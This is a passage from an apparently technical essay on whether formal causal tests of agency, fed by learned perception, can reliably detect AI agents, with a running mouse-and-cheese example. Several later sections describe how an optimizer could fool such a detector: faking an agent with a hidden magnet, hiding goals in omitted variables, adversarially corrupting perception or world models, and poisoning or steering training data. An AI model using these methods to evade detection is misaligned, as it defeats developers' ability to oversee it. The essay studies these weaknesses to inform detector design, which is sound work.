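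For example, in the grid with the cliff, MacDermott and colleagues took the best policy for a goal region of length 2 and scored it in two ways. It scored 21.4 against the goal they had set and about 32 against a goal that their algorithm fitted to the behaviour. The second score was higher because the policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, which looked like the pursuit of a narrower goal. They conclude that the score measures how much evidence a given set of variables provides, and that a low score doesn't rule out a goal.

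### Four choices behind every verdict

Abel and colleagues extend the problem from one algorithm to agency in general. They start from a common account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. They argue that checking each of these properties requires a prior commitment, and they call the four commitments together a reference frame. They also call the commitments arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than calling them underdetermined, because a choice is arbitrary if nothing favours one option over another, whereas it is underdetermined if the evidence rules out most options but leaves several.

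There can be more than one sensible place to draw the boundary between an agent and its surroundings. Abel and colleagues borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a person holds a stick. The stick may be part of the agent or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. Similarly, one can draw the boundary of a learning program around its whole neural network and its random-number generator, or around only the network's last few layers. This choice can affect which policy is optimal. But these examples involve only a few sensible boundaries. A boundary around the cheese and the left half of the mouse would be useless for predicting either animal or cheese.

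**Source of action.** A bird that flaps its wings originates the movement, unlike a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it. Abel and colleagues cite Kenton and colleagues' method as a way to make this distinction, and note that its answer depends entirely on the choice of causal variables. They formally claim that, in some cases, an agent appears under one plausible set of variables but not under another. The mouse model with only D is such a case if one considers it plausible, but it is a poor model for this question because it omits everything the mouse could be trying to affect.

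**Goals.** Any behaviour fits some goal. For example, we can say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees wants the room to be at 20 degrees. One goal fits every system, even a rock: if all outcomes are equally good, whatever the system does is optimal. This is the strongest argument that the choice of goal is arbitrary, but it only works when we can't experiment on the system. Kenton and colleagues assume that an agent always breaks ties in the same way. Under that assumption, a mouse that switches sides when the cheese moves can't be indifferent to every outcome, because an indifferent mouse would keep going to the same side. Experiments rule out many goals in this way, but sometimes more than one remains.

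**Adaptivity.** A program that follows a fixed table saying what to do in each situation is adaptive if any change in output counts, because its output changes with the situation, but not if only a change to the table counts. Abel and colleagues treat what counts as another free choice, but a sufficiently precise definition of agency settles it. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, only a change of policy counts, so the remaining choice is again where one round ends and the next begins.

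Abel and colleagues therefore make a good case that several frames are usually available, but a weaker case that the choice between them is arbitrary. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave to future work a mathematical definition of frames and a proof that agency depends on them. No such proof seems to have appeared.

### Whether agency is still objective

Kagan and colleagues reject frame-dependence in a footnote. They object that it makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system.

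A verdict about agency can depend on the choice of variables and still be objective, if that choice settles the facts. Similarly, a train's speed is different for someone on the platform and someone in the next carriage, but neither of them can choose what speed to measure. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, take this view of causal models. The choice of variables is partly subjective, but once a modeller has chosen them, the world determines which equations correctly describe the effects of interventions. Two people who use the same variables for the mouse should therefore get the same verdict. The comparison with the train is limited, because physicists have an exact formula for converting a speed from one frame of reference to another, and nobody has one for agency.

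The result of Kagan and colleagues' own test also depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. They class a system by the most complex kind of information processing it contains, so a larger boundary can put it in a higher class. A thermostat alone is in one of the two lower classes, but a thermostat together with the engineer who keeps redesigning it is in a higher one, because the engineer learns. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that boundaries are fuzzy, especially when one information-processing system sits inside another.

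The important practical question is how far good reasons can narrow the choice of variables. In *Causes and Explanations*, which defines what it means for one event to cause another, Halpern and Pearl call dependence on a model "a feature of our model, not a bug". People who disagree about a cause then have to argue about which model represents the situation better, as lawyers already do in court.

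### Rules for good variables

Halpern and Hitchcock say that no set of variables is uniquely correct, but they show that bad sets lead to identifiable mistakes. In their main example, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. If the model records only who threw and whether the bottle broke, nothing distinguishes the two throws, and both count as causes. If it also records whose rock hit the bottle, only Suzy's throw counts as a cause.

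Several rules follow from this and similar examples:

- The model needs enough variables to distinguish the cases people care about.
- Each variable needs enough values. If a gentle push on a door sets off an alarm but only a hard push opens it, a variable that records only hard pushes can't explain the alarm.
- The values of one variable must exclude each other. A variable that says either "Suzy's rock hit" or "Billy's rock hit" is faulty, because both rocks or neither could have hit.
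- Different variables must be logically independent. No experimenter could make "the mouse is on the right" false and "the mouse is eating on the right" true.
- Events at different times need separate variables. Otherwise a model may imply that a forest fire in June affects whether someone goes camping before it starts.

Kenton and colleagues give similar advice. These rules exclude malformed models, but all four mouse models in the table satisfy the rules about values, independence and time. The model with only D breaks only the rule about including enough variables, and one has to know what the mouse might want to see that it does.

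Halpern and Hitchcock also suggest adding variables until the answer stops changing. This works well for the mouse's decision, D, which is a decision in the model with X and remains one after the modeller adds U. The mouse's goal is less stable. If the mouse wants cheese only because it is hungry, adding a variable for hunger turns the cheese from a utility into a chance variable, just as adding the cheese turned the mouse's position into one.

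Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, proves that the answer to "did A cause B?" can alternate between yes and no forever as variables are added to a model, even if each new variable preserves all the earlier relationships. For example, a modeller might start with two unrelated facts, that a lamp is on and that a mouse gets its cheese. The modeller then adds a safeguard that normally works, and specifies that the mouse would go hungry if the safeguard failed while the lamp was off. The lamp now counts as a cause of the mouse's meal, because the meal would depend on the lamp if the safeguard failed. Adding another variable can make the lamp no longer count as a cause, and the modeller can repeat these two steps indefinitely.

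Halpern does not find this worrying, because each reversal requires something abnormal, such as the failure of the safeguard. He proves that if the modeller disregards such abnormal cases, adding variables can turn a cause into a non-cause but can't then make it a cause again. His theorems concern causes of single events, and nobody seems to have proved a counterpart for agency tests. A counterpart would help less against an adversarial optimizer, which can bring about abnormal circumstances on purpose.

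### Prediction, simplicity and the rock

Abel and colleagues also suggest choosing the frame that best predicts or explains what the system does, based on Dennett's view that people should treat a system as an agent when doing so is useful. This criterion favours a boundary around the whole mouse over one around its left half. It doesn't always distinguish between goals, because while the cheese stays on the right, "wants to be on the right" predicts the mouse's behaviour as well as "wants cheese" does.

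Frames that are too flexible also score well if they are judged only by how well they predict. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every measure of goal-directedness must exclude goals made to fit one system's behaviour. They do this by leaving the system's own actions out of the target, and mention penalising complicated goals as an alternative. The same problem arises when mapping physical states to variables, and philosophers have debated that version for decades.

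In 1988, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine that moves between a limited number of states according to fixed rules. Shagrir explains in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition* that this threatens computational theories of mind because a rock would have the same functional organisation as a person. John Searle similarly claimed that his wall was running the word processor WordStar.

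Grouping a rock's physical states in a certain way can make them match the states of an automaton. Suppose the automaton goes through the states A, B, A, B, and in the same time the rock, warming in the sun, passes through four slightly different physical states. If we define "A" as the rock's first or third state and "B" as its second or fourth, the rock has also gone through A, B, A, B.

The same method can map the rock's successive states to the behavior of a mouse: "cheese on the right, runs right", then "cheese on the left, runs left", and so on for any length of time. An agency test that used only this record could classify the rock as pursuing cheese.

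Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, argues that Putnam's argument fails because a real implementation must also behave correctly in circumstances that didn't arise. If the automaton would have gone from A to C on a different input, the physical system must have been disposed to make the corresponding transition. On his account, this makes a particular automaton very hard to implement. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, replies with a weaker version of Putnam's claim, that over a limited period every open system implements the sequence of states an automaton goes through while running a particular program. This weaker claim is enough to undermine a test that relies on recordings. A test that intervenes checks for what Chalmers requires, since the experimenter moves the cheese and sees what happens.

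Two online discussions locate the fault in the mapping. Petroncini observes that engineers fix the correspondence between voltages and bits before a computer runs any program, while only someone who already knows the computation can construct Putnam's mapping, and only afterwards. *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn* makes a related point about pairing consecutive whole numbers with the steps of any computation. The pairing only lists the steps, and the person who writes it down has to do all the computing.

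Interventions are not enough to establish agency if φ, the learned perception, can produce all the adaptation itself. Suppose φ takes the whole box as input and computes the rock's "direction" from the cheese dispenser. When the experimenter moves the cheese, the computed direction changes as a mouse's would, although the rock has done nothing. φ could even stop changing the direction whenever its input showed that the experimenter was handing out cheese at random.

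*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) establishes a general result of this kind for causal abstraction, a method for checking whether a neural network implements a given algorithm. Researchers map the network's internal activity to the algorithm's variables, replace part of that activity with activity from a different input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. If the mapping is unrestricted, then under mild conditions any algorithm matches any network perfectly.

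One of the proof's stronger assumptions is that different inputs always produce different activity in every layer. A flexible enough mapping can then recover the input from that activity and compute the algorithm's variables itself, which helps explain the result. Experiments tested this on tasks such as deciding whether two pairs of objects were both matched or both unmatched, and identifying who received something in a sentence. The agreement was nearly perfect even for networks with random, untrained weights. The mappings also worked on new test data, so they were not simply fitted to particular examples.

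This makes it harder to rely on Chalmers's reply alone, since the method already includes interventions and still accepts an untrained network. The mapping must also be limited. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* suggests allowing only linear mappings, which add up weighted measurements, if researchers have reason to think that the network stores the relevant information in that form. Otherwise they have to trade the mapping's accuracy against its complexity. For video of a mouse, a linear mapping from pixels to positions is unlikely to work, so φ has to be complex. It is a separate question whether learning under such limits leads to one set of variables or many.

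### Attacking the choice of frame

Whatever chooses the frame is part of the detector. If F stands for the frame, the detector calculates

verdict = T(φ_F(x)),

and an attacker can exploit F without changing the definition T or causing a single error in perception.

Suppose an AI earns reward for every box labeled "agent" and drags a scrap of fur around with a magnet under the floor. When the cheese moves, the AI learns to drag the fur the other way. When position no longer affects who gets cheese, it stops doing so. The camera reports the fur's movements correctly, and the formal layer correctly finds that they adapt to the cheese. The real agent is the AI, which is outside the box, and its decision is where to move the magnet, but the magnet isn't in the model. As with the mouse model without D, the algorithms then label the next variable, the fur's movement, as the decision. Adding the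 magnet to the variables would correct this verdict, but a better definition of agency or a better camera would not.

The choice of variables can also hide an agent. When developers use an agency test to screen trained networks, a network can pass the screening because its goals involve a variable the inspectors didn't include, even if it never manipulated the record of its internal activity. The mouse goes undetected in the model with only D for the same reason.

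Letting an algorithm choose the frame gives an attacker another way to fool the detector. If the detector picks the frame that predicts best, an attacker can alter the scene until a convenient frame predicts best, for example by keeping the cheese on one side so that a cruder description of the mouse predicts just as well. If the detector instead tries many frames and reports an agent when any of them reveals one, false alarms become more likely. With 100 frames that each wrongly report an agent 1% of the time, the chance of at least one false report is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, if the errors are independent. An attacker who can test scenes against the detector can cause a false alarm by finding a scene that fools just one frame.

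Requiring all the frames to agree makes an agent harder to fake but easier to hide, because a single frame that misses the agent blocks detection. Fixing the frame before seeing the data, as engineers do with voltages and bits, prevents the attacker from influencing the choice, but it also gives him time to find out which variables the frame leaves out.

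## How variables are learned and how an optimizer attacks them

After someone chooses a frame, a trained model still has to supply the values of the variables, and in some designs it also has to find the variables. The less a person specifies in advance, the less certain it is that the model's variables are the ones the agency test assumes.

### From pixels to variables

The most direct method is supervised concept recognition. A person chooses the variables, labels their values in many images and trains a network to reproduce the labels. The network that places markers on a mouse's face works this way. A concept bottleneck model does too. One network, g, turns an image into concepts that people can read, and another, f, turns those concepts into a verdict. *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (Sinha, Huai and colleagues, 2022) studies such models trained on photographs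 of 200 kinds of bird, using 112 concepts such as wing colour, and on X-rays of knees, using 10 medical concepts such as bone spacing. The formula f(g(x)) has the same form as T(φ(x)), except that f, unlike T, is learned from labelled verdicts.

Object-centric models learn without labels. The network compresses each frame into a few "slots" and redraws the frame from them. Because the slots compete for parts of the image, each one tends to describe a single object. One slot might hold the mouse and another the cheese, but a person still has to identify them before an agency test can use them.

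Causal representation learning tries to recover the causal variables and the graph that connects them. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) assumes that a small set of hidden variables z produces the measurement x through an unknown function, x = m(z). The aim is to learn a function that undoes m, and in a detector that function would be φ.

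Other methods, such as Beck and Ramstead's, search for boundaries between things. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* describes a simple version of their algorithm, in which a hidden state covers the environment, the boundary and the inside of an object. At each step, this state is a matrix A times the previous state, plus noise. A has zeros wherever an entry would let the environment and the inside affect each other directly. The algorithm looks for the labels and the remaining entries that best fit the recording. A cruder procedure groups variables that carry a lot of information about each other and checks whether each group has an approximate Markov blanket.

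### Why observation alone does not fix the variables

A model that learns variables without labels is supposed to find the separate factors behind the data, such as the mouse's position and the cheese's. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the data alone can't guarantee this. Suppose there are at least two factors and they are statistically independent, so that

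p(z) = p(z₁) p(z₂) … p(z_d).

Then infinitely many reversible functions turn z into a new set of factors with exactly the same distribution, even though each new factor depends on every old one.

For example, let z₁ be the mouse's position and z₂ the cheese's, and suppose that both follow the same bell curve around the middle of the box. Define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

The pair (u₁, u₂) has the same distribution as (z₁, z₂). A model that stores u₁ and u₂, and generates its images accordingly, predicts exactly the same videos as one that stores the two positions, so no amount of footage can show which model is right. But if an experimenter moves only the cheese, both u₁ and u₂ change. If a detector used u₁ as "the mouse's position", an object unaffected by the cheese would seem to respond to it.

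The theorem covers independent factors, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. It shows that success at learning without labels depends on whether the assumptions built into the model happen to suit the data, not that such learning always fails.

Locatello and colleagues tested how far the usual assumptions go by training more than 12,000 models, combining six methods, six settings of each method, seven sets of images and 50 random starting points. The random start and the settings affected the results more than the choice of method did. Some models separated the factors well, but the researchers found no reliable way to identify them without labels.

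### What interventions add

Interventions remove much of this uncertainty. Von Kügelgen and colleagues call an intervention perfect if it removes all influence of a variable's causes on it, as carrying the mouse to a square does, and imperfect if it leaves some influence, as putting sand on the ice does.

With two hidden variables, they prove that ordinary observation plus one perfect intervention on each variable is enough, barring finely tuned coincidences. With any number of variables, two different perfect interventions on each are enough. The learner doesn't even need to know which variable each intervention changed. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) writes the ambiguity that remains in such cases as

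learned variable j = ψ_j(true variable π(j)),

where π is a reordering and each ψ_j is a reversible function of one variable. The learned model might list the cheese third instead of first, and might measure its position on a stretched scale. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (2023) reaches a similar result for linear causal relations, up to order and scale. It adds that nothing better is possible in that setting, because nobody observes the hidden variables directly.

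This ambiguity does little harm to an agency test. Kenton and colleagues' first algorithm only checks whether the probabilities of one variable's values change when another variable changes, and renaming the values doesn't affect the result. A person still has to recognise which learned variable represents the cheese before they can use the detector to tell what the mouse wants.

Weaker interventions leave a more damaging ambiguity. According to results that *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026) summarises, they may identify each variable only up to mixing with its direct causes. The mouse's position directly affects whether it gets the cheese, so the learned "cheese" variable could blend eating with being on the right. The detector would then confuse the same two goals that it confuses when the model leaves out the cheese. *A Dialogue between Causal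 and Traditional Representation Learning* describes a coarser outcome, in which the learner recovers only blocks of variables. If the mouse's chosen direction and its landing square ended up in one block, the test could not distinguish a choice from a slip.

The guarantees also depend on demanding conditions. Von Kügelgen and colleagues assume that the number of hidden variables is known, that different states always produce different measurements, and that noise does not affect the measurements. *Causal Component Analysis* (2023) shows that recovering every hidden variable up to order and scale requires at least one intervention on each. For the mouse, this includes the direction it chooses, which is the hardest variable to set from outside. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) notes that researchers can also use other information, such as the order of events in time or several views of the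 same scene.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues' main results also assume that each intervention changes the rule for only one variable. An agent can violate this assumption by adapting. If the experimenter changes the ice and waits, the mouse changes its policy too, so two rules have changed. Learning the variables therefore requires brief interventions that end before the mouse adapts, whereas the agency test requires long ones. A detector that used the same recordings for both would violate the assumption that justifies trusting its variables.

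In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) tested how well these methods work on a real system. They built a tunnel with a coloured light at one end, two rotating polarizing filters, several light sensors and a camera. They controlled the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters, so they knew the true values of the five factors the methods should recover. They tested one method from each of three families.

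One was the method from *Learning Linear Causal Representations*. It received 60,000 images, including 10,000 for an intervention on each factor. On images from a noise-free simulator of the tunnel, the factors it recovered scored 0.891 for agreement with the true ones, where 1 is perfect. On the real images they scored 0.285, and five runs produced very different causal graphs. Gamella and colleagues attribute the drop to noise in the light source and sensors. Another method, which compares different views of the same scene, failed to separate the two filter angles even when one of the views was a sensor that tracked one angle almost perfectly.

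A simple network trained with labels recovered all five factors reliably from new images, so the images contained the information that the methods without labels failed to extract. Gamella and colleagues point out that their tunnel is much simpler than most scenes of interest, so a method that fails there will probably fail elsewhere. *Beyond identifiability* (2026) reports that researchers have made slower progress on methods that provably find the right variables as data accumulate than on proofs that the data determine those variables. For now, a detector pointed at a mouse would probably have to rely on labelled variables, and the network would still have to recognise "cheese" after a person had defined it.

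### Too many boundaries

Boundary-discovery methods also produce too many possible answers. Beck and Ramstead point out that every microscopic element has a Markov blanket at every moment, and that the number of blankets grows combinatorially with the number of elements. Allowing boundaries to move adds many more. They therefore apply Occam's razor, preferring the division that gives the simplest description of how the whole system changes over time.

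They tested this on a simulated Newton's cradle, the desk toy in which a swinging ball strikes a row of hanging balls and the ball at the far end swings out. The algorithm most often labelled the moving balls as the object, whichever side they were on, and the nearly stationary ones as the environment. Its second most common labelling made the stationary balls the boundary between the object on one side and the environment on the other. An older method that assumes a fixed boundary found a single object centred on the middle ball, however many balls were swinging.

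The new algorithm divided the cradle either as one pendulum or as two groups of balls. People also see it both ways, so Beck and Ramstead reasonably count this as a success. It is a problem for an agency test, because the two divisions give the test different objects with different inputs and outputs. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* points out that the algorithm finds whichever blanket the data best support, with no guidance about what that blanket should mean or do.

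### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) give the best argument that the world itself fixes some variables, in *Natural Latents*. They begin with evidence that different minds tend to form the same concepts. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have most of the candidate meanings. Different neural networks also seem to develop similar internal representations. Wentworth and Lorell then ask when such agreement is guaranteed.

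Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observable things, O₁ and O₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. Alice's latent Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once one knows Λ, O₁ and O₂ are independent.
- **Redundancy:** O₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is O₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas in a closed container comes close to meeting both. Any reasonably large chunk of the gas gives a precise estimate of the temperature, and given the temperature, the detailed motion of molecules in one chunk reveals almost nothing about the motion in a distant chunk.

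If Bob's latent also satisfies mediation, it must contain all the information that O₁ and O₂ share. By redundancy, Λ is part of that shared information, so Bob's latent determines Λ. Redundancy is also necessary for this guarantee. Bob could choose O₁ or O₂ as his latent, since either trivially satisfies mediation. Alice can therefore be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's only if O₁ and O₂ each determine it on their own, which is the redundancy condition.

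This supports part of what an agency test needs. Wentworth and Lorell show that the bias of a die is an approximate natural latent between its first 500 rolls and its next 500. A long recording of the mouse has the same structure once the mouse's learning has settled. Either half of the recording is enough to estimate the mouse's policy, how slippery the ice is and how often the cheese is on each side. Once those three are known, the rounds in one half give almost no further information about those in the other. The mechanisms in Kenton and colleagues' test are therefore not just imagined by the modeller, which one critic had feared they were.

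However, the natural latent here is the whole bundle of policy, ice and cheese, along with anything else that stays constant, such as the colour of the mouse's fur. Two natural latents over the same observables determine each other, but they may encode the information differently. An agency test needs a version that lists policy, ice and cheese separately, but a scrambled version, like u₁ and u₂ above, is just as natural.

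Natural latents also don't always exist. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be calculated from either observable alone and the two observables are independent given that quantity. Alice and Bob must agree beforehand on how to divide what they see into O₁ and O₂, which is itself a choice of frame.

Interesting cases are usually approximate, so the size of the errors matters. Wentworth and Lorell also use a looser kind of natural latent, for which redundancy only requires that O₂ add nothing about Λ once one knows O₁, and vice versa. In *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, they announced a proof that any loose natural latent implies a strict one of comparable quality, but one step was invalid. A computer-checked proof followed a year later, in 2026, showing that the strict version's total error is at most a constant times the loose version's.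 The constant was first 1,771 and later 96. Even with 96, a loose error of 0.01 bits guarantees only a strict error of at most 0.96 bits, nearly as much information as a yes-or-no variable can hold. Numerical experiments suggest that the best possible constant is about 2, which would make the result far more useful.

### Average accuracy and searched states

A small average error can hide cases where the error is large. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails came up more often in each. On average, the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. Nearly all of this comes from the roughly 6% of coins that are almost fair, where the uncertainty is close to a full bit. Anyone who can choose the coin can pick one of these, and the two batches will often disagree.

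The same applies to the accuracy of learned perception, which is an average over ordinary scenes. Suppose φ misreads one ordinary scene in 10,000. A developer who tests it on 1,000 random clips has a 90% chance of finding no errors. An optimizer that tries 100,000 random arrangements of the box has a better than 99.99% chance of finding at least one. A search that uses the network's past responses to choose its next attempt usually needs far fewer tries. It can also try scenes outside the ordinary range, where φ's accuracy was not measured.

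An optimizer can look for such errors in four parts of a detector:

| Part of the detector | What the optimizer must control | Possible false verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| The value of a variable | Something the sensor records, such as an object in the scene or the signal itself | An agent invented, hidden or given the wrong goal |
| The grouping of measurements | Which things move or change together | Two agents merged, one agent split up, or an object given another object's behaviour |
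| A learned simulator | The scene from which the simulation starts, or which actions it simulates | An agent invented, hidden or given the wrong goal |
| The training data | Some of the examples, or the training itself | Any of these, often only when a chosen signal is present |

### Making a value misread

To invent an agent, an optimizer needs perception to report movements that follow the cheese. It can hide the mouse by making perception report the same direction in every round, so that the mouse's policy never seems to change. It can also misrepresent the mouse's goal by making perception mistake the cheese for something else, such as a lamp, so that the mouse seems to want light.

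Sinha and colleagues tested an attack that slightly alters images to erase concepts the model had correctly detected, without changing its final prediction. The attack erased 62% to 67% of the targeted concepts, depending on the images, when the two networks had been trained together, and 44% to 56% when the concept network had been trained first and separately. An ordinary attack that did not target the concepts erased at most 4%. An attacker therefore has to target the variable layer to change it, but can then often succeed.

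Sinha and colleagues' best defence was to train on altered images as well, which reduced the attack's success rate to 1% for the X-rays, 18% for handwritten digits and 23% for the birds. The X-ray figure is encouraging, but an attack on the X-rays counted as successful only if it changed a concept's value by a large amount. The training also used the same general kind of small alteration as the attack, so the figures may not apply to attacks that use patches or physical objects. In Plinskiy and colleagues' more recent tests, even the most robust video classifier lost about half its accuracy.

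An attacker can also make perception produce a particular false scene. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) describes attacks on the images entering a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change after each action. One attack makes the network treat the current scene as a different one that the attacker has chosen. On one simulated navigation task, a planner using the world model still succeeded in 38 of 50 runs under this attack. When the planner had to start from scratch, it succeeded in only 4 of 50, and the attack turned 59% of its actions by more than 135 degrees. An agency test is in some ways more exposed than a planner, because later observations can correct a planner's course, whereas the test calculates a verdict from the values it receives.

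False values can also agree across sensors. *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) studies vehicles that combine a camera with a laser scanner. An attacker who alters the laser readings can shift a car's perceived position by more than 40 metres while its outline still overlaps almost completely with the car in the camera image. The attack works because the shift is along the camera's line of sight, and a single image gives little information about distance. The altered readings still have the shape of a real car, so defences against small distortions don't help. In a case study, Hallyburton and Pajic exposed such an attack by comparing where each sensor placed a van relative to a nearby truck.

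In the mouse example, a second camera at a right angle to the first would make this kind of false position harder to maintain. The second camera would not help if the optimizer could influence both cameras, as it could if it controlled the box.

### Changing what counts as one thing

An optimizer may leave every measurement correct but change how the detector groups them. The simple clustering procedure has weaknesses that could allow this. It tends to merge agents that share resources or interact closely, treats several solar panels as one unit if they all respond to the sun in the same way, and often misclassifies variables that rarely change during the recording.

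Someone who wanted to hide one of two mice could therefore train them to move in step. Someone who wanted to create a false agent could make a scrap of fur move together with a cheese-seeking device elsewhere in the box, so that the detector drew one boundary around both and attributed the device's behaviour to the fur as well. Stretching an agent's activity over a long period could instead exclude part of the agent, because a variable that changes only once in the recording may end up outside the boundary.

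The evidence for this kind of attack is weaker than the evidence for misread values, because these experiments didn't include an adversary. The Newton's cradle result suggests that a small attack may sometimes be enough. Beck and Ramstead ran their algorithm at least 10 times and kept the result with the best score. Where two divisions score almost equally well, an optimizer only has to change the scores slightly to change which one is kept. A fixed list of objects would prevent this, but the detector would then miss any agent that didn't match an object on the list.

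### Exploiting a learned simulator

Kenton and colleagues' test requires many experiments, and running them all on a live mouse would be slow. A developer might instead train a world model on recordings and use it to predict what would happen if someone moved the cheese. The formal layer would then receive predicted results in place of real ones.

This can bring back the reliance on surface cues that the formal definition was meant to avoid. Suppose the recordings contain many mice, and all of them follow the cheese. If the developer shows the world model a clockwork toy with fur and whiskers, the model may predict that the toy will follow the cheese too, because it looks like a mouse.

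*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) treats the general problem mathematically. A world model is exploitable if it implies that one policy is better than another when the reverse is true in the real environment:

predicted value of A > predicted value of B, but true value of A < true value of B.

The paper proves that such reversals are essentially unavoidable when there are many policies to compare. It also derives a "safe horizon", a length of time during which a looser form of exploitation does not occur. These theorems are about ranking policies, not judging whether something is an agent, but they matter for Kenton and colleagues' test. That test is based on changes in the policy an agent prefers, and a world model that ranks policies wrongly can predict the wrong change.

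Recent experiments show that planners can find such errors without any intention to deceive. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) studied two standard planning methods on publicly released world models. Both methods try many action sequences and move their search toward those with the lowest predicted cost. As one method kept searching, the predicted cost kept falling, but the true cost stopped falling or rose. Earlier work had described this method as comparatively robust to model errors. Limiting the size of actions removed only some of the bad plans, and the world models themselves could not detect them.

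*Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) gives an example from a humanoid robot learning to lift a box. Inside the world model, the policy learned to move the robot's hand into a lifting pose, which made the box jump into its grasp. It also learned to pull the box closer without touching it. *HaWMPO* (2026) warns that general-purpose robot policies may also learn to exploit a world model's biases instead of learning actions that work.

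*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) explains why searching makes these errors more likely. World models usually train on recordings of experts, but a planner chooses actions only to improve its predicted result, so it often reaches states the recordings hardly cover. Even small errors then grow, because each prediction is the starting point for the next.

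This is especially a problem for the causal agency test, because a simulated version has to predict every round until the mouse has finished learning, which may be far beyond any safe horizon. Simulating a change that lasts only one round is more reliable, but it doesn't show whether the mouse adapts.

A corrupted simulation also might not affect a robot's ordinary performance, so a developer could miss it. *Attacking the Trusted Imagination* (2026) found that small changes to an image can strongly corrupt a robot model's prediction of the future while barely affecting the robot's success at its task. In some designs, the robot's actions depend only loosely on that prediction. An agency test that uses the prediction would be using the corrupted version even though the robot seemed to be working normally.

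To correct the world model in the humanoid example, the developers ran the exploiting policy on the real robot, recorded what happened and trained the model further on those recordings. Afterwards, the box no longer jumped or slid by itself in the examples that the policy had exploited. This is good evidence that developers can repair particular errors, but they had to perform the suspicious actions in reality, which the simulator was supposed to make unnecessary. The equivalent for an agency test would be to perform at least the experiments on which the verdict depends.

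### Corrupting the training data

An optimizer that can influence training may not need to search for errors later, because it can help create them. An attacker might add examples that train the perception network to output the wrong position whenever a certain mark appears in the box. The network could still be accurate on ordinary clips, so a standard test would not reveal the change. Similar attacks exist for systems that combine a neural network with a symbolic program.

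*When the World Lies* (2026) extends this kind of attack to world models. The attacker trains a model on a mixture of normal and marked examples, and someone else then uses it with an ordinary planner. The attack changes the consequences the model predicts for actions, so the planner's own search leads it to a bad choice, even though the model contains no simple rule linking the mark to a particular action. The attacker must control the training, which is a much stronger position than being able to place an object in front of a camera. The attack is most relevant to developers who use a model that somebody else has trained.

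An AI system can also gain some influence over training without access to the training code. *Closing the Train-Test Gap* proposes correcting the trajectories that a planner produces and training the world model on them. The repair of the humanoid's world model also used recordings of the policy that had exploited it. In both cases, the optimizer's behaviour determines which situations enter the new training data. If the recorded outcomes are correct, this data usually improves the model where it was wrong. But an optimizer that benefits from a verdict could avoid situations that would expose the model's remaining errors, leaving them uncorrected. Developers can limit this by choosing some of the situations themselves and measuring the outcomes with equipment that the system can't affect.

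## How perception errors pass through a formal test

A formal layer stops a perception error only if its verdict is the same for the false values as for the true ones. When the definition is fixed, one can work out in advance which errors will not change the verdict.

### Two parts, one classifier

Let A be the set of all variable values for which T returns "agent". The detector then returns "agent" for exactly those recordings that φ maps into A. It turns pixels into one of two labels, so the definition of an adversarial example applies to it just as it does to an end-to-end classifier. The attacker looks for a permitted change δ such that

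T(φ(x + δ)) ≠ T(φ(x)).

Such a change exists whenever φ maps some recording within the permitted distance of x to the other side of T's boundary. The attacker can read T's definition, pick values that give the verdict he wants, and attack φ until it outputs them, so he doesn't need to find a flaw in T. Corallo and colleagues study attacks in which the attacker can alter images and labels in the training data but not the symbolic program, so he can influence the program only through the concepts that the network perceives. They use "reachability" to mean how often one fixed false value is enough, which depends on the program.

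T can still give the correct verdict despite some errors. Suppose a freezing rule requires the mouse's back to move at less than 1 centimetre per second, and no permitted attack can change φ's estimate of that speed by more than 0.5. An attack then can't make a mouse running at 5 centimetres per second count as freezing, but it could do so for one creeping along at 1.2. In general, the verdict can't change if the distance from φ(x) to T's boundary is greater than the largest error an attack can cause. The definition sets that boundary, but the size of the largest error depends on the trained network.

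### Total variation distance

Many networks report probabilities instead of single values. Let p(z) be the probability that φ gives to the values z before an attack, and q(z) the probability afterwards. The total variation distance between the two distributions is

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(z) − q(z)|,

where the sum runs over all possible values z. This equals the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to any event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

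To get the probability of "agent", a fixed T adds up the probabilities of all the values in A. Adding can cancel differences between p and q but can't create new ones, so

TV(verdict before, verdict after) ≤ TV(p, q).

This is a case of the data processing inequality, and it holds for any fixed T, including one that makes random choices.

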